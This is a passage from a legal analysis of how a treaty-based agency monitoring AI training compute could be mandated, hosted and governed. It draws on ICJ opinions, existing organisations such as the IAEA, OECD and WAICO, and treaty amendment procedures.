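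The WHO's request failed because of which body made it, since the Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly on the same day.

The Agency could easily make the same mistake. Because states would create it out of concern about what large models can do, its board might conclude that it was entitled to assess whether a particular model was dangerous. But its function would be to count FLOP, which it can do whether or not the model is dangerous. Under the reasoning of the 1996 opinion, assessing danger would be a separate function, and a catch-all clause at the end of the mandate would not authorize it.

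The three dissenters mostly accepted the principle of speciality but disagreed with the majority about what the WHO had asked. Koroma (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, thought the majority had turned a question about health obligations into one about the legality of weapons in general, and had then read the WHO's mandate too narrowly. He pointed out that in earlier cases the judges had reworded clumsy questions and answered them. Weeramantry argued that states never meant UN bodies to have entirely separate fields. Aircraft ventilation, for example, concerns both the health and aviation organisations, and nuclear waste concerns both the WHO and the IAEA. He added that the WHO had called for a ban on chemical and biological weapons in 1970, apparently without any member objecting that this was outside its mandate.

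*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) argues that an organisation must be able to ask whether a member has broken its constitution, because it may have to respond to the breach. Shahabuddeen also thought the majority had answered this question while claiming not to, because if the WHO had no competence over the legality of nuclear weapons, its members could have no duty under its constitution to refrain from using them. The majority held that the WHO could not seek an interpretation of its constitution on matters outside its functions, which seems to assume the point in dispute. Shahabuddeen's first argument matters most for the Agency, whose main legal question will always be whether a member has broken the founding treaty. The treaty should therefore expressly grant the power to address that question.

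### Six functions under a mandate to "monitor compute"

Suppose the treaty says only that the Agency shall "monitor compute". The table gives the likely result for six things the Agency might want to do.

| Function | Could the mandate imply it? | What needs express words |
|---|---|---|
| Receive declarations | Yes | The members' duty to file them |
| Demand further information | The power to ask, yes; a duty to answer, doubtful | The duty to answer, and a deadline |
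| Inspect sites | Only by agreement with each state | Entry without fresh consent |
| Change the threshold | No, though the Agency could recommend a change | Any binding change |
| Publish findings | Totals, probably | Confidential figures and findings of breach |
| Order a training run to stop | No | The whole power |

**Receiving declarations.** The power to receive reports is implied, because the Agency can hardly monitor anything without it. But this power does not oblige anyone to send reports. Unless the treaty also imposes a duty to report, State A could decide whether and when to do so.

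**Demanding further information.** Suppose State A declares the example run at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Agency calculates from the number of chips and the dates that this implies a utilisation of about 12%. Monitoring would be pointless if the Agency could not ask why, but whether State A must reply is arguable. In 1949 the judges gave weight to the members' duty to assist the UN. If the Agency's treaty contained a similar duty to cooperate, a court might well find that a member had to explain figures it had already filed. That duty would be a weak basis for demanding the firm's electricity bills and internal logs.

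**Inspecting sites.** An implied power must be essential to the Agency's work, and a right of entry fails that test because the Agency could monitor compute, though badly, from declarations, satellite images and electricity data. Entry also interferes with a state's control over its territory, which is the core of its independence. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court held that one state may not exercise its power on another's territory without a rule that permits it, and that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. States that lack this power individually can't give it to an organisation through vague wording. An inspection also exposes trade secrets and perhaps military work, and a parliament's approval of a treaty on "monitoring" is very weak evidence that it agreed to that exposure.

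The Agency could probably claim an implied power to make an inspection agreement with State B, but State B could refuse or attach conditions. An express inspection power in the treaty would remove that choice, and judges would not have to read it narrowly. In a 2009 dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation on the San Juan river, the International Court of Justice repeated that limits on sovereignty are not to be presumed, but held that this is no reason to read a treaty clause restrictively when it does limit sovereignty.

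**Changing the threshold.** If the Agency lowered the threshold from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a firm had split the example run evenly across four sites, all four sites would be above the new threshold. Members would owe reports they had never agreed to make. This is in substance a treaty amendment, which needs the members' consent. They can consent in advance by writing into the treaty a power to change the number (the later section on how the organisation's rules bind states covers the voting).

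**Publishing findings.** Publication requires nothing of any state and takes place on no state's territory, so there is a stronger case for treating it as an implied power. That power probably covers yearly totals. The case is weaker for an individual firm's figures, because the Agency can monitor compute while reporting to its members in private, and publication might breach a duty of confidence. A finding that a state has breached the treaty is a legal judgment. After the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on the World Health Organization's request about nuclear weapons, it would be risky to assume that a body set up to measure an activity may also rule on whether it was lawful.

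The Agency can know a run's size without having the power to order the run to stop. In 1962 the International Court of Justice located the UN's power to give binding commands to an aggressor in the Security Council and Chapter VII of the Charter, not in the UN's general purposes. A stop order would also have to bind a private firm, which only State A's law could do directly. The treaty should probably rule this power out expressly, since governments may be more willing to give the Agency access to data centres if it can't shut them down.

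### A sufficient mandate clause

In plain words, a clause that avoided these doubts would run roughly as follows.

1. The Agency's purpose is to verify how much compute developers use for training runs above the threshold, and where that compute is.
2. Each member must declare every such run by a firm that has its seat there, wherever the chips are, and every data centre above a stated size under the member's jurisdiction or control. An annex sets the contents and the dates.
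3. The Agency may ask a member for any information it needs to check that a declaration is correct and complete. The member must answer within 30 days and must have laws that let it obtain the information from firms.
4. The Agency may inspect declared sites. It may also inspect any other place under a member's jurisdiction or control if the board finds reasonable grounds to suspect undeclared compute there. The member must admit the inspectors. An annex sets the notice they must give and protects secrets.
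5. The board may change the threshold in the annex, within stated limits and by a stated procedure.
6. The board decides whether a member has complied with the treaty, and may publish that decision after hearing the member. The Agency may publish totals, but not a firm's confidential data.
7. The Agency may not license, cap or stop a training run.
8. The Agency has the further powers it needs to carry out these functions. It may not use this paragraph to impose new duties on members or to enter their territory.
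9. A member or the board may refer any dispute about the Agency's powers to a named tribunal, whose ruling binds them both.

Paragraphs 3 and 4 each pair a power of the Agency with a duty of the members, because a right to make requests is of little use if members may ignore them. The purpose in paragraph 1 is deliberately narrow. A broader one, such as "to promote the safe development of AI", would support more implied powers but would probably deter some of the states whose data centres matter most.

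The clause also specifies which decisions belong to the board. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, from the 1962 case, observes that when a treaty gives a function exclusively to one organ, it must be because the founders cared how that organ was made up. A state might let a board on which it has a vote judge whether there are "reasonable grounds", but not a director-general acting alone.

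### Who decides when the Agency has gone too far

The UN has no constitutional court. States drafting the Charter rejected proposals to give the International Court of Justice the final say on what the Charter means, and the Court concluded in 1962 that each UN organ must, at least in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction. If the Agency followed the same model, its board would rule on its own powers, and those rulings would be presumed correct.

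The World Health Assembly did this in 1993, against its lawyer's advice, and learnt three years later that it had been wrong. It found out only because it had asked the Court for an advisory opinion, and the Court had to check its own jurisdiction before answering. If the Assembly had simply declared nuclear weapons illegal, probably no court would have reviewed the declaration.

Advisory opinions would be an unreliable safeguard for the Agency. Only UN organs and bodies authorised by the General Assembly can request them, and they are not binding. The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay after the 1962 opinion. Under the Charter, a member that is two years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the Assembly, but the Assembly held almost its whole 1964 session without formal votes to avoid deciding whether to apply the rule.

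Without a tribunal, a member that thinks a demand is unlawful will refuse it and wait to see what the others do. A powerful state can do this more easily than a weak one. Paragraph 9 of the model clause would give both the same remedy, but it would also let a cheating firm's government delay inspections. The treaty should therefore require the member to admit inspectors while the case is pending, unless the tribunal orders otherwise.

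When the wrong organ of the Agency acts, the consequences are milder than when the Agency as a whole lacks the power to act. If the director-general hired an aircraft for an inspection that only the board could order, the decision would breach the Agency's internal rules. The aircraft company could still expect to be paid, because an agent who exceeds his authority can sometimes bind the organisation towards outsiders, as the International Court of Justice noted in 1962.

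### How practice can widen a mandate

The meaning of a mandate can change without amendment. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 requires interpreters to take account of later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties" about what a treaty means. In the *Certain Expenses* case, the judges relied on the General Assembly's annual budget resolutions, which had included money for peace and security since 1947 and had usually passed without a dissenting vote. The UN Charter says that the Security Council's substantive decisions need the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long adopted such decisions even when a permanent member abstains. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971 because UN members had generally accepted it.

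Suppose the Agency has the power to collect figures on training but starts asking about inference as well. If every member answers for ten years without protest, a tribunal could reasonably conclude that they have agreed to read the treaty that way. If four members object each year, it could not, even if a large majority of the board approves the questionnaire each time, because the convention requires agreement among the parties and the board's practice shows only what the majority wants. For the same reason, the judges in 1996 refused to count the WHO's contested resolution as practice in its own favour and gave no weight to isolated passages in older resolutions.

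Inspectors have seldom gained access to new places through practice alone. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA's staff separated their proposed reforms into those that existing agreements already allowed, such as taking environmental samples where inspectors had access, and those that needed new legal authority. Wider access needed new authority, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model protocol for states to sign.

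### The objection from consent

Critics of implied powers object that they let organisations go beyond what states agreed to. A parliament approves a text, and years later judges or officials find further powers in its purposes. Hackworth raised this concern in 1949, when he argued that an implied power must flow from one that the treaty grants expressly. The majority that year inferred powers from the UN's duties, and by 1962 the judges presumed an action valid if it was appropriate to one of the UN's purposes. Each test gives the organisation more room than the one before. The Agency would face unusual pressure to rely on implied powers, because its subject changes so quickly that any list of functions will soon look out of date.

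Defenders reply that the members agreed to the task as well as the text, and that no drafter can foresee everything the task will require. It would be odd to create an inspectorate and deny it the power to insure its inspectors because nobody had thought to mention insurance. Defenders can also point to 1996, when the judges did enforce limits. Members can also control the body by amending the treaty, withholding money or leaving.

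The reply is convincing for powers over the organisation's own staff, contracts and budget, but much weaker for powers over members. Amendment usually requires the agreement of the states that like the new power, and a country has little choice if it must leave the Agency to escape one unwelcome inspection. The case law already largely reflects this difference. Judges have implied internal powers generously but have insisted on consent for powers over member states. Paragraph 8 of the model clause makes this practice a rule. The founders could also require the board to notify members whenever it relied on paragraph 8, and give them a year to overrule it.

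## Whether an existing organisation could take on the task

Governments might prefer to give compute reporting to an organisation that already has a budget and a staff. That organisation would need legal personality and a mandate that covers compute. Its members would have to include the states that host frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China. It would also need a way to receive confidential industrial data, because competitors could learn a good deal about a firm's next model from its chip count and training schedule. None of the candidates meets all four conditions.

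| Candidate | Legal personality | Does the mandate cover compute? | US and China | Confidential industrial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes | No, atomic energy only | Both | Yes, on nuclear sites |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Yes | Doubtful | Both | No system designed for it |
| OECD | Yes | Probably, as economic policy | US only | Possible, but its AI reports are public |
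| Network of national AI institutes | No | Testing of models | US only | Only through each institute's own agreements |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Through the Council of Europe | Not for most training before release | US has signed | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Through the UN | Study and discussion only | Both, as UN members | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Probably, once its agreement is in force | Civilian AI, with no known reporting duty | China only | No known system |

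### Nuclear and telecommunications agencies

The IAEA's mandate does not cover AI compute, although the agency otherwise seems well suited to the task. The United States and China both belong to it, it employs trained inspectors, and Article VII of its Statute forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret" they learn at work. But Article III lets it apply safeguards to a state's activities, at that state's request, only "in the field of atomic energy". The principle of speciality would therefore require the IAEA to decline a state's invitation to count the chips in its data centre, even if the data centre ran on power from a reactor whose fuel IAEA inspectors could check.

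States have previously given the IAEA a large new task without amending its Statute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the agency responsible for checking that countries without nuclear weapons did not build them. This was possible because the Statute already allowed the agency to apply safeguards when the parties to an arrangement asked for them. A compute treaty could not rely on the same clause because it would not concern atomic energy.

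An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the IAEA's General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. It then binds every member, though a state that dislikes it may leave. Three early amendments took roughly one to five years to come into force. The conference approved another in 1999, to enlarge the governing board, but it still lacked enough acceptances 25 years later. The new task could also harm the IAEA's existing work, because a government angry about a data centre inspection could retaliate by obstructing nuclear inspectors.

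The ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and sets standards for communication networks, has a slightly better claim. Its constitution defines telecommunication as the transmission of signals or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or optical systems. Chips exchange signals constantly during training, so a lawyer could argue that a training run is telecommunication. But that reading would let the ITU regulate the inside of every laptop. A court that followed the 1996 opinion on the World Health Organization would probably reject the argument.

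Governments already notify the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) of radio frequencies they assign, and it records them in an international register. Other governments need to see the entries to avoid interference, whereas a developer would want its compute figures kept secret. The ITU is a more plausible place to agree on a method for counting FLOP than to keep a register of compute. It cannot compel governments to adopt the recommendations of its study groups, but *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, notes that states and firms work together in these groups and that governments often copy the recommendations into national rules.

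### Bodies that already work on AI

The OECD, a group of nearly forty mostly rich countries, is known as a research body, but its founding convention also gives it legal powers over its members. Under Article 3, members agree to supply the information it needs for its tasks, and Article 5 lets it adopt decisions that bind them. Its economic mandate is probably broad enough to cover statistics on chips and data centres.

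So far, the OECD has not used these powers for compute. In February 2025 it launched a voluntary reporting framework for developers of advanced AI, based on a code of conduct that the G7 countries had agreed in 2023. Developers describe how they identify risks, test models and protect them from theft, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework doesn't require a FLOP total for each training run, and the OECD doesn't carry out inspections to check the answers. Even if OECD members made compute reports compulsory, China, which is not a member, would have no duty to file them, and it could join only if every existing member agreed.

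The network of national AI institutes is not a legal person and has the same gap in membership. Its British and American members see confidential material when they test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the main developers. But those agreements are with the national institutes, so the network has no right to the information.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States signed on the first day, but China has not signed. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to report to a conference of the parties on how they protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI.

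Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with those values. The example run would therefore normally fall outside the convention until the firm released the model, long after a declaration would have been most useful. The parties could amend Article 3, but a conference on human rights would still have to audit data centres.

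### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the only candidate that governments set out to create as an organisation for AI. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, its planned headquarters, on 16 July 2026. The agreement describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists the original signatories, and Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more that signed two weeks later.

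| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Caucasus | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | None |
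| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The total had reached 38 by 12 August. The signatories include no G7 country and no member of the European Union.

It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. A treaty of this kind usually creates the organisation only after a set number of signatories have completed their domestic approval and notified the depositary, the government that keeps the official record, which here is China. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a decision that appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and was still working to get the organisation running, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

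Russia's government accepted the agreement later in November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, as Vesti.ru reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports a first WAICO summit in Beijing, but this doesn't show that the agreement is in force, since signatories can meet before a treaty takes effect.

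*Интеллектуальное большинство*, an opinion piece by Sytnik, gives the most detailed account of the agreement, based on the text that Russia's foreign ministry published. WAICO is open to every state and has two permanent organs, a council and a secretariat. Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. With 38 members, that majority is 26 votes, so the other members could formally outvote China.

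Sytnik does not mention a clause on legal personality, but WAICO probably does not need one. Its founders gave it a treaty and called it independent, which strongly supports legal personality under the will theory. A council that can overrule any single member also meets the main test of the autonomy theory. Countries that do not join could still dispute WAICO's legal personality.

WAICO's known powers are modest. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a regional communications body to which six of the signatories belong, lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software among WAICO's main functions. Sytnik adds training and joint projects. None of these functions requires a member to declare a training run or admit an inspector. Members settle disputes through consultation, with no compulsory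 arbitration, and WAICO has no permanent body of independent scientists.

Two features of WAICO would cause problems if its members later added compute reporting. It covers only civilian uses of AI, so a government could exempt a data centre by calling it military, and inspectors would have no authority to check. The council may also accept voluntary funding from companies. Sytnik found no limit on one donor's share and no public register of donations, so a frontier developer could end up providing much of the funding for the body that checked its figures.

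American membership seems unlikely. The United States leads Pax Silica, a rival coalition on AI and its supply chains, and has drafted a warning that it may exclude countries that also join the Chinese system. Sytnik expects the first test to be Kazakhstan, which belongs to both. If the United States issues the warning, countries could have to choose between joining a reporting body and having access to American chips.

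### A framework convention with protocols

The Völkerrechtsblog post, which appeared eight days after the signing, starts from China's 2025 proposal and argues for a much stronger WAICO that would set binding safety standards, monitor compliance and help settle disputes. The post compares an intergovernmental organisation with bodies led by experts, campaign groups or single projects, and concludes that only an intergovernmental organisation offers a well-established route to binding commitments. It also proposes borrowing from the other models, for example by giving affected communities and developers a formal voice.

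The post treats the IAEA as a warning because its Statute took years to conclude and its members often reach deadlock when their interests differ. It therefore recommends that states first agree on general aims and permanent organs in a framework convention, then add specific duties through later treaties, called protocols, as agreement grows. States used this method to protect the ozone layer, with a general convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting particular chemicals in 1987.

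The approach would partly suit compute reporting, because State B could join the organisation before deciding whether to accept inspections, and the protocol's members could set their own voting rules. But a protocol binds only the states that ratify it. If State B joined the convention but never ratified an inspection protocol, the organisation would have no right to enter its data centres. The signed WAICO agreement could serve as the initial general agreement, since its members can conclude another treaty among themselves, but nothing obliges them to do so.

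The post also proposes a Compute Resource Consortium under its own protocol, alongside a facility for evaluating frontier models. The consortium would organise cooperation on computing resources, so receiving declarations would probably need a separate protocol.

### The UN's place in AI governance

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write assessments meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The dialogue is a meeting where governments and others discuss AI governance. The panel may study how much compute developers use, but it has no right to obtain figures that a firm has not disclosed.

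In July 2026, after the panel released its first assessment in Geneva, Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argued that the UN works only on the "demand side" of AI, producing principles and monitoring the technology's effects on society. He said it has no meaningful presence on the supply side, where firms build and release frontier systems. It has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work and no arrangement for evaluating training runs, he argued. Britain and the United States can test frontier models before release, and he asked why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance.

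His remedy is a small, permanent evaluation unit that would draw on existing UN resources such as the computing centre. Developers would extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American institutes to cover the unit. He thinks they would gain a credential that other governments trust and avoid separate deals with each country. He concedes that neither the US nor the Chinese government shows much willingness to allow outside access, but points out that the same seemed true of nuclear technology in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work.

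The diagnosis is largely right for compute, but the nuclear comparison is less encouraging than Accascina suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union created an inspectorate together, but the treaty that later made comprehensive inspection compulsory applied that requirement only to countries without nuclear weapons. Countries with nuclear weapons open civilian sites to inspection voluntarily. An Agency that worked the same way would be weakest in the two countries whose developers it most needed to check. A voluntary unit could still train staff and earn some trust, but a developer could withdraw as soon as the questions became awkward.

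### A body created by the General Assembly

Accascina's unit would not need a treaty. The UN General Assembly could also establish a compute register without one, because Article 22 of the UN Charter lets it create subsidiary organs by resolution, which parliaments do not have to ratify. The register would operate under the UN's legal personality, and all 193 member states would be entitled to take part.

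The UN General Assembly created a similar reporting system for weapons in 1991, the UN Register of Conventional Arms. It asked governments to report their imports and exports of tanks, warships and other major arms each year. More than 120 governments did so around 2000, but participation later fell well below that. Reporting is voluntary, and the UN does not carry out inspections to check the reports.

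A compute register would have the same limits. The Assembly generally can't impose duties on members beyond paying their share of the budget, so State A could ignore questions about a low figure. Observers would also need the consent of any state they entered. A firm might hesitate to send trade secrets to an organ whose rules a majority of governments could change. The register would probably work best with national totals, which reveal less about any one firm.

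### Security Council action under Chapter VII

Unlike the Assembly, the Security Council can impose measures that bind all UN members, including those that object. It can do this under Chapter VII of the Charter once it finds a threat to the peace. Two of its resolutions come close to what the Agency would need.

Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War, gave Iraq 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq also had to admit inspectors from a new UN commission, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. These obligations applied to a single country that had just lost a war, and the formal ceasefire depended on Iraq accepting the resolution. Even then, Iraq's early declarations left out a great deal.

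UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from April 2004, requires every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. It also set up a committee to follow progress. But it only "calls upon" governments to report, which is weaker than an order, and it created no inspectorate. Several governments objected at the time that the Council's fifteen members were making law for everyone else.

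A Security Council resolution on compute reporting would have to combine inspections with worldwide reach, which the Council has never done. The Council would also have to find that large training runs threatened the peace. It has wide discretion to make such a finding, but doing so would be much more controversial for an ordinary commercial model than for Iraq's weapons.

The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, and either could veto the resolution. If both were willing to let it pass, they could probably conclude a treaty too, so Chapter VII does little to solve the main political problem. Its advantage would be that a resolution could bind countries that refused to join a treaty. It could require State C, for example, to report the 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the firm ran there, provided the duty covered each site's share of a large run.

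The veto can also make a resolution hard to end. If the resolution had no expiry date, the Council would need a new decision to repeal it, and any permanent member could block that. Governments that were unsure about the threshold might therefore agree only to a resolution that lapsed after a few years unless the Council renewed it.

### Amending an old mandate or writing a new treaty

Amending an existing organisation's statute has not always been quicker than founding a new organisation. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's Statute came into force less than four years later, in July 1957. The 1999 amendment to that Statute is still not in force. WAICO went from proposal to signature in under a year. It probably moved so fast because the agreement places few obligations on its members, and a treaty with inspection duties would take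 longer.

New treaties can stall as well. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since 1996 but is not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. If the Agency's treaty also required both countries to ratify, either could stop it from taking effect. Without that requirement, the Agency might begin work without access to most of the world's frontier developers.

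A successful amendment to the IAEA's Statute would bind about 180 states at once, including any that had voted against it and did not leave, whereas a new treaty would start with no members and each state would have to ratify it separately. But because an amendment would bind its opponents too, they have a reason to block it. This may be why enlarging the IAEA's board, a much smaller change, proved so difficult.

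A new treaty would offer more legal certainty than an amendment to an existing one, because its mandate clause could be written for compute. An amendment would add compute to a treaty written for uranium or telephone networks, and lawyers would have to work out which of the old powers applied to data centres. Relying on a vote of the existing members without an amendment would be the least certain option, and it did not work for the World Health Organization.

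The two methods can also be combined. In November 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, the OECD's council set up the International Energy Agency as an autonomous body within the OECD. Three days later, 16 countries signed a separate treaty that gave the agency its tasks, and they began applying it provisionally at once. The treaty requires members to gather information from oil companies and pass it to the agency's secretariat, with limits that protect commercially sensitive details. The agency could use the OECD's legal personality and administration, while its powers came from its own treaty.

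This is probably the most useful precedent here for compute. Governments could place the Agency inside an existing organisation, take over its staff rules and immunities, and write the reporting and inspection duties in a new treaty. The choice of host would still affect who joined. Full membership of the International Energy Agency is open only to OECD countries, and China has taken part since 2015 as an associate. Associates can share data and attend meetings without accepting the treaty's obligations, so if China had the same status in a compute agency, its developers would have no duty to report to it.

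## How the organisation's rules bind states

A state that joins the Agency accepts the duties in the founding treaty, such as filing declarations and admitting inspectors. Its parliament can read these duties before ratifying the treaty, but not the rules the Agency would make later. The reporting threshold is the rule most likely to change, and the procedure for changing it would determine which members had to follow the new threshold.

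An organisation's decision binds its members only if the founding treaty gives it that effect. Otherwise it is a recommendation, which members should consider in good faith but may decline to follow. Many organisations issue both binding decisions and recommendations. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which cover how countries detect and report outbreaks, are binding law. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* says that the advice the WHO's director-general gives under those regulations in an emergency remains non-binding after recent changes to them. If the Agency could only advise, a member that preferred a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could decline to follow a vote for 10²⁵, however large the majority.

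### Reservations and withdrawal

When a state joins a treaty, it can make a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a clause for that state. State B might ratify but reserve the right not to declare data centres that its armed forces use. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. A blanket military exception would probably be incompatible with the purpose of a treaty meant to find every large training run, but members could argue for years about a narrower one. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) avoids such disputes by forbidding all reservations, and the Agency's treaty could do the same.

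A state can also leave the treaty. Parties to the Montreal Protocol may withdraw on one year's notice, once they have spent four years under its first controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, though the state must explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Ninety days would be too short for the Agency, because State A could give notice while the firm was still assembling its chips and leave before training began. A year would give the other members more time to react. Leaving would not cancel a breach that State A had committed as a member.

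### A lower threshold for sixty members

Suppose the Agency has 60 members and most want to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The change would cover smaller runs and make large ones harder to hide. If the reporting duty applied to each site separately, the firm in the running example would have to split its run between 32 data centres instead of four to avoid reporting.

State B opposes the change. One of its companies is about to train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and State B does not currently have to declare this training run. Whether it would have to after the vote depends on which of five existing procedures the founders copied.

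### Amendment by ratification

Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the parties that agree to it. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), follows this rule. Two-thirds of ICAO's assembly must approve an amendment. The assembly also sets how many members must ratify it before it comes into force, which must be at least two-thirds of the total. The amendment then binds only the members that have ratified it. Under the same procedure, an amendment in the Agency would need at least 40 ratifications, and State B could stay at 10²⁶ FLOP indefinitely by not ratifying.

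Ratification can also take more than a decade. In May 1984, eight months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, ICAO's assembly approved an article prohibiting states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The article came into force on 1 October 1998, according to a footnote in the official text (ICAO, 1944). If frontier training compute kept doubling every six months, as in the estimate Ansari cites, it would double almost 29 times over a period that long.

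The assembly can press reluctant states to ratify an amendment by deciding that any member that fails to do so within a set period after the amendment takes effect will lose its membership. If State B lost its membership, the same threshold would apply to all remaining members, but the Agency would no longer receive State B's declarations.

### Aviation standards

ICAO has a faster procedure for technical rules. Article 37 of the Chicago Convention lets it adopt international standards on subjects such as airworthiness and air traffic control, which it publishes as annexes. Article 90 requires two-thirds of ICAO's council to approve a change to an annex at a meeting called for that purpose. The change takes effect within three months of being sent to members, or later if the council decides, unless a majority of all members register their disapproval. The council has 36 seats, so 24 council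 members can adopt a change, and 97 of ICAO's 193 members would have to object to block it.

Article 38 removes much of this power. A state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it needs a different rule, may depart from the standard if it notifies ICAO. When an existing standard is changed, the state has 60 days from adoption to notify ICAO, which then informs the other members. State B could therefore notify the Agency that it was keeping 10²⁶ FLOP, and its company's run would lawfully go undeclared, though the other members would know that State B was departing from the standard.

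Völkerrechtsblog attributes the near-universal adoption of ICAO's standards to Article 38, which lets every state see which others have departed from them. That probably helps, but airlines also have a commercial reason to want their governments to comply. When an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must record the shortfall, and the aircraft may then enter another state only with that state's permission. A model trained in State B needs no such certificate to cross a border, so notification alone would put much less pressure on State B.

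### Health regulations and the American rejection

An opt-out procedure binds every member that does not object in time. The WHO's constitution provides one for regulations on five subjects, including quarantine, which the World Health Assembly can adopt by simple majority. Under Article 22, the regulations then take effect for all members except those that send a rejection or reservation by the deadline. The European Union restates this rule in a decision on the latest changes to the regulations. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, contrasts this procedure with the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, an ordinary treaty that needs ratification.

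States once had 18 months to reject a change to the health regulations, and changes took effect after 24 months. Amendments made in 2022 cut these periods to 10 and 12 months, counted from the director-general's notice. The assembly adopted the next set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. These created a new highest level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency". The director-general notified states on 19 September 2024, and they had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which came into force on 19 September 2025, more than 15 months after their adoption.

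The British government spent the ten months reviewing the amendments and accepted them all, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025). In a statement quoted by the Indonesian website Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan, the United States complained of inadequate public input and an expanded role for the WHO. South Centre called the rejection misguided.

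Ten other states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Seven of the eleven did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first, and they planned to withdraw their rejections afterwards. Germany's cabinet adopted the necessary bill only on 16 July 2025, three days before the deadline. The shorter timetable therefore seems to have led some governments to reject amendments whose content they did not oppose. Four states had rejected the 2022 amendments that introduced this timetable, so the longer periods still applied to them. As a result, the text and dates of the regulations differ from country to country.

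Under this procedure, State B would have ten months to reject the lower threshold. If it did so, its company's run would stay undeclared. If it missed the deadline, it would have to declare such runs after the twelve months ended. It could also accept the lower threshold with a reservation, perhaps for university research. Under the health regulations, a reservation stands unless at least a third of the other states object. If they do and the state refuses to withdraw the reservation, the assembly decides by majority vote whether the reservation is compatible with the regulations' purpose.

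### Ozone adjustments

The Montreal Protocol is one of the few treaties that let a majority of states tighten a duty for the rest. Article 2(9) allows the parties to adjust the limits on ozone-damaging chemicals it already controls. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which must include most of the developing countries with special terms under the protocol and most of the other parties. Six months after the UN circulates the decision, it binds every party, including those that voted against it.

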